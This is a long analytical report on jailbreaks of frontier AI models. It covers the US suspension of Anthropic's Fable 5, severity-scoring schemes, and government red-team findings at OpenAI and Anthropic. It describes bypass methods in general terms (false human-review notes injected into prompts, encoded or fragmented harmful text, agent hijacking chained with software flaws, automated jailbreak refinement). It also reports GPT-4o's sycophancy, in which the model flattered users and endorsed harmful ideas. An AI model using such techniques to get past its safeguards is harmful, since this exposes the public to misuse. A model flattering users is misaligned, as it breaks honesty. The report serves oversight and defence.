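Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could find without any jailbreak. The government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow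 jailbreaks.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

One outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, is on record as having read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Anthropic had given her the report, but her reading is still better evidence than most of the press commentary. Techzine also judged the jailbreak "minor" at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics. The news reports that call the capabilities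 ordinary rely on Anthropic's own comparison and do not cite any independent replication.

The administration's public case was much thinner. Officials described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. One official told Axios that the government did not consider other models a threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This remark suggests a better argument than the one officials made. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had obtained with what weaker models could produce, but the researchers may not have obtained everything their technique made possible. If the request to fix some code also worked on a much harder program, Fable 5 might find flaws that no other public model could.

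Anthropic responds that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". Settling this would require using the technique on Fable 5 and counting how often it finds vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find but Opus 4.8 cannot. Anthropic's post does not give results from such a test.

The exploit is also awkward for Anthropic. Its first statement mentioned only that vulnerabilities were found, while its account of 30 June mentions the exploit code too. In July Anthropic placed exploit development in the high-risk category and wrote that "we block the automatic generation of exploits". It makes an allowance for vulnerabilities that other models can find, but states none for exploits that other models can write. Under those categories, this part of Amazon's finding looks like something the classifiers should have stopped, rather than routine work that they block out of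 caution. Anthropic can still argue that the code did no harm, since Haiku 4.5 could write it too.

The number of jailbreaks is unclear. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, while Axios reported only that other companies had called officials. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. If there were others, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not cover them.

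On this evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about the report itself, because its claim is specific and the one named outside reader agrees with it. The officials' wider worry has not been tested publicly.

### The new classifier

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, on 26 June, for a set of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company of "significant progress", according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Although Mythos 5 was less guarded than Fable 5, it may have been easier to release because Anthropic knew who was using it. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days offline.

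In response to Amazon's finding, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise and block the behaviour described in the report, using methods like those in the experiments above. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

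This is a quick patch. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that the filter only detects the request and sends it elsewhere. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker who repeats Amazon's request may lose very little. The patch removed hardly any danger if Anthropic is right about the severity. If the officials are right, it helps only to the extent that it also catches requests aimed at harder targets, and Anthropic has published no figure for that.

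The 99 per cent figure comes from Anthropic alone. The company does not say how many prompts it tested or how far they differed from Amazon's wording. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports 99.9 per cent and Jacobs reports about 99 per cent, but both attribute the figure to Anthropic, so neither independently confirms it.

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tried both the old and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic's account of this verdict is available, without CAISI's methods or numbers, and it does not confirm the 99 per cent figure. The praise seems to cover the old safeguards too. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had come to distrust because of Amazon's report.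 Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

On 29 July, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers needed less than $300 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro and a similarly small sum for Grok 4.5, whereas the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. The results give some independent support to Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 is hard to misuse for serious attacks, but they did not retest Amazon's technique, which drew out much milder behaviour.

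Nobody outside Anthropic has measured the effect on ordinary users either. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and it has little reason to invent this, but it gives no rate. Some security professionals had already complained that the first version blocked routine defensive work. Moussouris had argued that defence will not keep pace with attack unless all AI models help defenders in exactly the way Amazon's researchers had asked. The hospital programmer with the login page is now somewhat less likely to get an answer from Fable 5, although Opus 4.8 will still help her.

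Anthropic does not say when the classifier was ready. Since such a patch normally takes days at most, analysis and negotiation probably took most of the 18 days. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and the chance to test the safeguards Anthropic builds in response. It set up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock and opened a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

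A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release date several times and that the government had not objected. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". President Trump said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "responded very responsibly".

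### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic attributed the trouble partly to the lack of a common measure of jailbreak severity. At the start of July, it published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS, the scoring system for ordinary software vulnerabilities. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

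A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

| Axis | Question | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools he already has? | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and techniques |
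| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | Already public |

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total gives a provisional level, which the scorer may raise but never lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output dangerous enough to require a response by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to patch, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other open findings.

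*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists two of Anthropic's worked examples from opposite ends of its jailbreak rating scale: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and an SQL injection example from common tutorials (CJS-0).

Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that many Java applications relied on. An attacker who got a server to log a certain line of text could run commands on it. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, and assumes that no other tool could. Capability gain is then above zero, so the scorer continues. If the jailbreak works only for this flaw, breadth adds nothing to the score. If it works on the first try, the score for ease is high, and if somebody has posted it online, discoverability gets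 full marks. If the total is still low, the scorer can raise the level, because Anthropic gives a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that is serious by itself.

Now suppose the same jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today. Every scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0, even if the prompt is easy and thousands of people have it. CJS rates what the jailbreak adds for an attacker, so the finding can be CJS-0 while Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS score of 10, which rates the flaw.

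### Who scores, and against what

The score for Amazon's finding depends heavily on one axis, capability gain. Anthropic's tests with weaker models suggest a gain of zero, which would make the finding CJS-0. A scorer who believed that the technique could reach Mythos-level abilities would rate the gain highly, and the other axes would raise the total further, because the technique had found several vulnerabilities, apparently took a very plain request and had been described in press reports. Anthropic and the officials, who disagreed without a scale, could still have reached scores several levels apart from the same facts. Using the draft scale would at least have shown them that capability gain was the question to test.

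Anthropic's draft does not name an independent scorer. Developers have the best access to their models and the logs, so they would probably score findings about their own products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe their incentive to score low. The rule against lowering a level offers some protection, but only after the score has been calculated. Before then, a developer can get a low rating by choosing a generous list of comparable tools and scoring capability gain at zero.

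CNAS would have the government score jailbreaks. Hayum proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test it on models across the industry and then judge its severity. His criteria overlap with Anthropic's but also include depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an agent that carries out extended tasks. The official response would rise with severity, from a patch to broader fixes to the safeguards, identity checks and finally withdrawal. In June, officials went almost directly to withdrawal. Identity checks might have let Anthropic obey the order without cutting off its American customers. However, the government has its own interests and was a party to this dispute.

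The moving baseline is a sensible guide to which jailbreak to patch first. If an attacker can get the same help from an open model running on his own computer, blocking it in Fable 5 protects almost nobody. But the baseline also lets ratings fall when nobody has fixed anything. Each time a developer releases a stronger model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models add less to what attackers already have. Anthropic's draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" among an attacker's existing tools, but doesn't specify whether a rival's model counts as it normally behaves or as it behaves after a cheap jailbreak. The difference could matter a good deal, since two of the four models FAR.AI tested could be jailbroken for under $300. Several developers could each rate a jailbreak at zero by pointing to the others' models, while the total help available to attackers kept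 growing.

The draft also gives most weight to help for experts. Anthropic asks whether a jailbreak is useful to people who already know the field "and not only novices", and it gives a lower rating to techniques that require an expert to pick out the good results from many bad ones. This weighting is reasonable for rare, difficult attacks, but for common ones, such as breaking into servers that lack last month's patch, a jailbreak that turned thousands of beginners into competent attackers might do more damage than one that saved an expert a week of work.

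Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar scheme. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's. The Forum scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four axes: capability gain and scope, which measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which measure likelihood. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. As in the earlier scheme, capability gain has the most influence and the baseline moves as models improve. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak given a zero may still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it under its ordinary policies and standard security ratings.

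Under the Forum's scheme, a jailbreak gets the top capability score, 3, if the model then performs cyberattacks about as well as it would with no safeguards. Scorers could test this on 100 difficult vulnerabilities. If public tools found 10 of them and Mythos 5 found 70, a result of 11 for Fable 5 with Amazon's prompt would mean a capability gain close to zero, while 65 would mean a gain close to the maximum. Somebody independent would still have to run the test and publish the result. The Forum was taking comments on the scheme until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

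## Government testers' findings at OpenAI and Anthropic

The order against Fable 5 was an exception, because government testers normally attack AI systems by agreement with the companies that build them. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement that gave the US institute now called CAISI access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Both companies also work voluntarily with UK AISI.

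In September 2025 the two companies described what this testing found. The institutes' statements, UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), are a few paragraphs long and refer readers to the companies' posts for details. Most of what the public knows about these findings therefore comes from the companies that had to fix the problems. CAISI's praise for the new Fable 5 classifier was also reported by the companies.

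### What the testers could see

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers early versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, along with the scores that the classifiers gave to their attempts. An attacker with an ordinary account sees only an answer or a refusal. Suppose the system blocks everything that scores above 0.5, and a tester's rewording lowers a request's score from 0.97 to 0.80. The classifier blocks both versions, so an outsider would learn nothing from the change, but the tester can see that the rewording helped and build on it.

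Anthropic also supplied models with every level of safeguards, from none to the full set. Testers can compare the answer a jailbreak gets with the unprotected model's answer to see whether it is equally good or garbled. The company also gave testers details of the safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities and the specific requests it prohibits, so they did not have to guess where to look.

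OpenAI gave UK AISI similar help for its tests of safeguards against biological misuse, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI could read the written-out reasoning (chain of thought) of the models that monitor conversations, which can reveal why a monitor let something through. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards for some tests, since one safeguard can hide a weakness in another. It also turned off account bans so that AISI could keep trying after hundreds of blocked requests.

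OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of these advantages, and that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for them to reach. That is a fair point about severity, but a handful of testers with a few weeks need some advantage to find what a large number of outsiders might find over a year.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture, and the team later attacked the released version. The team found two new security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

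CAISI at first considered the flaws useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection, and the whole chain worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but the OpenAI post it summarises names CAISI. The mistake shows that an engineer triaging each flaw separately could reasonably have rated both low and closed two reports that together let an attacker take over a user's session.

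OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. It does not describe the fix, but the kind of flaw probably explains much of the speed. CAISI's exploit chained traditional software vulnerabilities with an AI attack, so fixing any one flaw in the chain would have stopped it. Fixing only the ordinary software would have left the agent as easy to hijack as before.

OpenAI does not mention a retest by CAISI. A retest would have taken little effort, because an attack that works half the time has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing ten times in a row. Ten failures would have shown that OpenAI had broken this chain, but would not have ruled out CAISI finding another.

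### More than a dozen reports on biological misuse

UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations based on AISI's findings.

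AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of classifiers. The engineering changes included fixes for configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Better classifiers would not have helped, because the material never reached them. OpenAI does not say how severe the reported vulnerabilities were, how long each fix took, or whether every report led to a change.

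AISI kept attacking the improved versions, so it retested the fixes for the flaws it had found. OpenAI relays AISI's view that the full moderation system became substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal attacks towards the end, but they required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings while AISI was developing them. Those warnings would probably have got an ordinary account banned. AISI's later boundary-point attack on GPT-5's classifier also ran on accounts exempt from bans.

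In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Developers can evidently make jailbreaking much harder in a short time, at least for the dangers they concentrate on, but AISI had still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

### A patch and a redesign at Anthropic

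Anthropic lists five examples of what the government testers found, some before release and some after, and its responses differed a good deal.

The testers could use prompt injection to get past early classifiers, for example by adding a false statement that a human had reviewed the conversation. Anthropic says it has patched these vulnerabilities.

The redesign followed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack rather than just block that one code. CyberScoop attributes the decision to the jailbreak's severity, while Anthropic cites the underlying weakness. Severity may not determine the fix needed, since a severe finding with a narrow cause may need only a patch, while a milder one may expose a fault in the design.

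Anthropic does not describe the new structure. The weakness resembles the coded answers that led to the single classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The government testers' finding may have contributed to that paper, which appeared a few months later, but Anthropic does not connect the two in its post.

The other three findings led to more gradual changes. Anthropic improved its detection of ciphers and substituted characters, and adjusted its filters to catch harmful text that attackers had broken into innocent-looking pieces. The testers had also built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published the post.

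Anthropic gives no repair times and no success rates from before and after the changes. The institutes tested several successive versions of the classifiers, so they probably attacked some of the repairs, but Anthropic does not report the results.

### GPT-5.5: a jailbreak in six hours

In 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI reported the results in its system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

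According to the card for GPT-5.5, published in April, AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber question OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI does not say how many questions there were. It also does not say how much of the classifiers' output AISI could see, so an outsider might need much longer.

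OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards and gave AISI a version to check. That version had a configuration problem, and AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway. It does not explain the problem or say whether it sent AISI a corrected version later.

Nothing suggests that the faulty version was deliberate. OpenAI's decision not to wait for AISI to test a working version is harder to excuse, because AISI already had the jailbreak and rerunning it would presumably have taken a small fraction of the time it took to develop.

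OpenAI writes in the card's next paragraph that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. But it describes those campaigns separately from AISI's test, and does not state that the final version blocked AISI's jailbreak.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: jailbreaks in every round

OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards for its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes, much like Anthropic's probe. If they detect a likely harmful answer, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it. The company says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. They also interfere with some legitimate work, so users can retry a blocked request on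 a less capable model.

UK AISI attacked the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI changed them after each set of reports. AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions in real time. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks in which the model searched for vulnerabilities and developed exploits, and they did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

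OpenAI considers universal jailbreaks the most important to stop. The company reasons that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker who needs a new trick for each one will soon get stuck. If each exchange had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, a task of 100 exchanges would get through without a block about once in 38,000 tries (0.9^100). With a universal jailbreak, the attacker can reuse the same trick throughout the task.

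OpenAI says that by the launch on 9 July it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI had reported. It makes a stronger claim about the findings of four private red-teaming organisations, saying it fully mitigated them before launch. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI promised more testing with AISI but did not report that AISI had tested the released version.

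The repeated rounds are more informative than a single retest would be. Each change may well have stopped the jailbreak that prompted it, but AISI kept finding others, so the changes did not remove the general weakness. In the 2025 work on biological misuse, attacking became harder for AISI as the rounds went on. OpenAI reports no such trend for cyber misuse. This may be partly because ordinary security work looks so similar to an attack. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biological material but only 80.6 per cent of the high-risk cyber material.

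OpenAI still had reasons to release the model. Sol had not reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework, and in OpenAI's tests it could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. Attackers also risk losing their accounts while developing a jailbreak. These arguments would be stronger if OpenAI had published how many warnings AISI's attacks set off, which would help show whether ordinary users would have had time to finish a jailbreak before losing their accounts.

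### When the developer does the retest

OpenAI also ran its own search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using computing time equivalent to about 80 years on a single A100, a common AI chip. Its engineers tested the best universal jailbreak from that search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6 per cent without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of the tasks at first and on none after further changes.

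OpenAI gives no before-and-after figure like this for AISI's jailbreaks. The figure is good evidence that the changes stopped this one attack, but OpenAI devised the attack, made the fix and assessed the result itself.

The company has since begun to retest old findings routinely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, says the company tried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical cyber level. Programmers call this regression testing, and it guards against the common problem of a new version bringing back an old fault. According to the system card, previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced exploits that met the test's criteria, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. OpenAI does not say whether AISI's jailbreaks were among those it retested.

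A developer can replay an old attack thousands of times with little effort, which no outside tester could match. But replaying tests only the original attack, while the person who found it can examine how the fix works and change the attack. OpenAI's internal red team can do this too, although its members work for the company that wants to release the model. The team's searches found additional jailbreaks of Astra, which OpenAI says it mitigated.

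The card's section on jailbreak testing of Astra covers tests by four private organisations, none of which found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, and a separate test of the biological safeguards by SecureBio. It includes no safeguard test by AISI. On 28 September AISI published a study of Astra's behaviour in simulated cyberattacks, so the omission does not mean that it had lost access to OpenAI's models. Without a safeguard test, though, readers cannot tell whether the team that broke Sol's safeguards in every round would have found Astra's harder to break.

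### Which repairs the finders confirmed

The table separates what the developers did from what the finders are on record as having confirmed.

| Finding | Developer's response | Confirmation by the finder |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent (CAISI, 2025) | Fixed within one business day | None reported |
| More than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards (UK AISI, 2025) | Changes to the product, policy enforcement and classifiers | General view that the safeguards became much stronger, relayed by OpenAI |
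| False notes that got past Anthropic's classifiers (government testers, 2025) | Patch | None reported |
| Encoded universal jailbreak at Anthropic (government testers, 2025) | Redesign of the safeguards | None reported |
| Universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 (UK AISI, 2026) | Several updates | UK AISI could not verify the final version |
| Universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol (UK AISI, 2026) | Work to reproduce and mitigate each one | None reported for the released version, and UK AISI expected similar jailbreaks |

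Only OpenAI's biological safeguards have anything like a confirmation from the testers who broke them, and it covers the whole system rather than any single repair. The other repairs may also be sound. Both companies worked closely with the testers, with daily contact at Anthropic during critical phases. This must have shortened the steps that delay most reports, since nobody had to search for a reporting form or persuade an engineer to take the finding seriously. But the only repair time in these accounts is one business day, for ChatGPT Agent, so there is little evidence that such access generally leads to fast repairs.

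The developers also decide how prominently to report a bad result. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's unfavourable findings on GPT-5.5 and Sol. However, the Sol card opens with a list of the six most important things to know about the model's safety that omits AISI's success in every round. An earlier card, for a limited preview of GPT-5.6, describes OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks but has no section on AISI's safeguard tests.

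Both institutes work with the companies they test. UK AISI describes its purpose as informing governments and helping developers strengthen their systems, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, writes that President Trump gave the centre the task of collaborating with leading American developers. Both institutes depend on the companies for the classifier scores, unprotected models and internal documents they need for their work. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result without the company's consent could get less access next time. Nothing in these cases suggests that either company has made such a threat, and AISI published its boundary-point attack against both. But because the arrangement is voluntary, AISI could not make OpenAI supply a working copy of GPT-5.5 or delay the release until AISI had one. The further testing promised for Sol has not led to a public report, judging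 by the titles on AISI's blog up to late October 2026, none of which is about that model's safeguards.

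## Internal test results and the decision to release: GPT-4o, a Meta chatbot and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 without UK AISI's confirmation because the company alone decides when a model is ready. It also considers warnings from its own staff when making that decision. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers felt something was wrong with the model. A Meta chatbot failed most of the company's red-team tests on harm to minors, and Meta says it never launched that chatbot. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release.

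### GPT-4o: testers' unease and users' approval

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it sought the user's approval at the expense of honest answers. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful ideas.

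OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the increased sycophancy to the mix of reward signals that scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

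An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user plans to spend all her savings on a food truck. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If engineers add a second signal that favours flattery just as strongly and also counts for a fifth, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, even though tests of either addition alone would have found nothing wrong.

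Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use stored test questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage suggested that they liked it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they informally call a "vibe check". Some of them worried about its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

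OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. A red team might have missed the problem anyway, because sycophancy can occur when a user wants praise for a business plan and has no intention of attacking the model.

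OpenAI says that in the end it had to decide whether a few testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to withhold an update with good test results. It launched the update, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

The users' approval deserved less trust than it got, because thumbs-up ratings had helped both to train the update and to judge it. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up will do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. The testers' impressions were at least independent of those ratings.

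OpenAI could also have delayed the launch for a few days to measure what the testers had noticed. Engineers could have given 100 bad plans to the old and new versions and counted how many each one praised. If the old version had praised 10 and the new one 30, the difference would have been unlikely to be due to chance. But somebody would first have had to guess that flattery was bothering the testers, and their description, "slightly off", gave little indication of that.

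OpenAI watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, a quick patch that OpenAI says removed much of the harm, though it has given no figure for how well it worked. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback removed the cause, but it was possible only because OpenAI still had an earlier version.

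### What OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight and did not mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He thought much better of the second account, published on 2 May, which acknowledged those doubts and listed changes to release reviews. It reminded him of a good postmortem after a service outage.

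The promise about communication is the easiest to check. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance, and it promised to explain even subtle updates, including their known limitations. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed safety documents for small updates, such as a change to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an update of 7 October, covers mental health and deception of users as well as jailbreaks. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept this promise for the updates it names, but outsiders cannot tell how many unnamed updates it makes.

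The evidence on sycophancy tests is weaker. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it was adding them to its release process. The health and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include conversations with simulated users about mental health and tests of whether the model deceives people about its code, but none of their headings mentions sycophancy. Some of these tests may measure it under another name. OpenAI had also promised only to run sycophancy tests, so it could have done so without publishing the results.

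OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before launch, but there seems to be no public record of whether it took place. Outsiders also cannot tell how much weight managers now give to a tester's hunch.

Most importantly, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and other behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

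### Meta: failure rates that came out in court

At Meta, a red-team report dated 6 June 2025 recorded how often a chatbot broke the company's own content policies. The public learned of it in 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, took Meta to court over design choices that he said exposed children to predators. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, cited the results as an expert witness. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* confirms his role and the highest failure rate, 67 per cent.

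According to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, Briefly's summary of Axios's coverage, the chatbot failed 66.8 per cent of tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6 per cent of those on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8 per cent of those on suicide and self-harm.

These rates do not apply to ordinary conversations, because red teamers choose difficult requests. But with a failure rate of 66.8 per cent, three independent attempts would produce at least one forbidden answer about 96 per cent of the time. This was hardly a borderline result, so the case gives little idea of what Meta would have done if the rate had been 5 per cent.

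Meta replied that it had not launched the product its red team had tested. If so, the test did what a test before release should do. But McCoy's testimony suggests that the testing may have come too late. He argued that red teaming should come before public release, particularly for products that minors may use. According to Briefly, Meta AI Studio, a tool for making personalised chatbots, had been open to the public since July 2024, eleven months before the report.

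Both sides could be right if the red team tested a new product while AI Studio stayed open. Meta's reply would then be true but would not cover the chatbots people were already using. Meta had paused teenagers' access to AI Studio shortly before the testimony, which suggests that it was also concerned about the public product. Coverage of McCoy's testimony and Meta's reply doesn't give the tested product's name or the date of the decision to drop it, which would settle much of the question.

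The trial mainly concerned Meta's social networks, and the chatbot results became public during it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), jurors examined extensive internal correspondence and child-safety reports, and heard from executives, engineers and former employees turned whistleblowers. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* reports that the state's lawyer also offered a lower calculation of $1.3 billion, based on an estimate that 21 per cent of teenage users had been harmed on the networks. Meta's lawyer called the state's damages request "a shocking number".

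With so much money at stake, a company's lawyers might well prefer that its red team put less in writing. But the same report helped Meta's defence, because the company could cite it as the reason for cancelling a launch. Meta could not have done so if managers had read the finding and overruled it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: worse than its predecessor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, one day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

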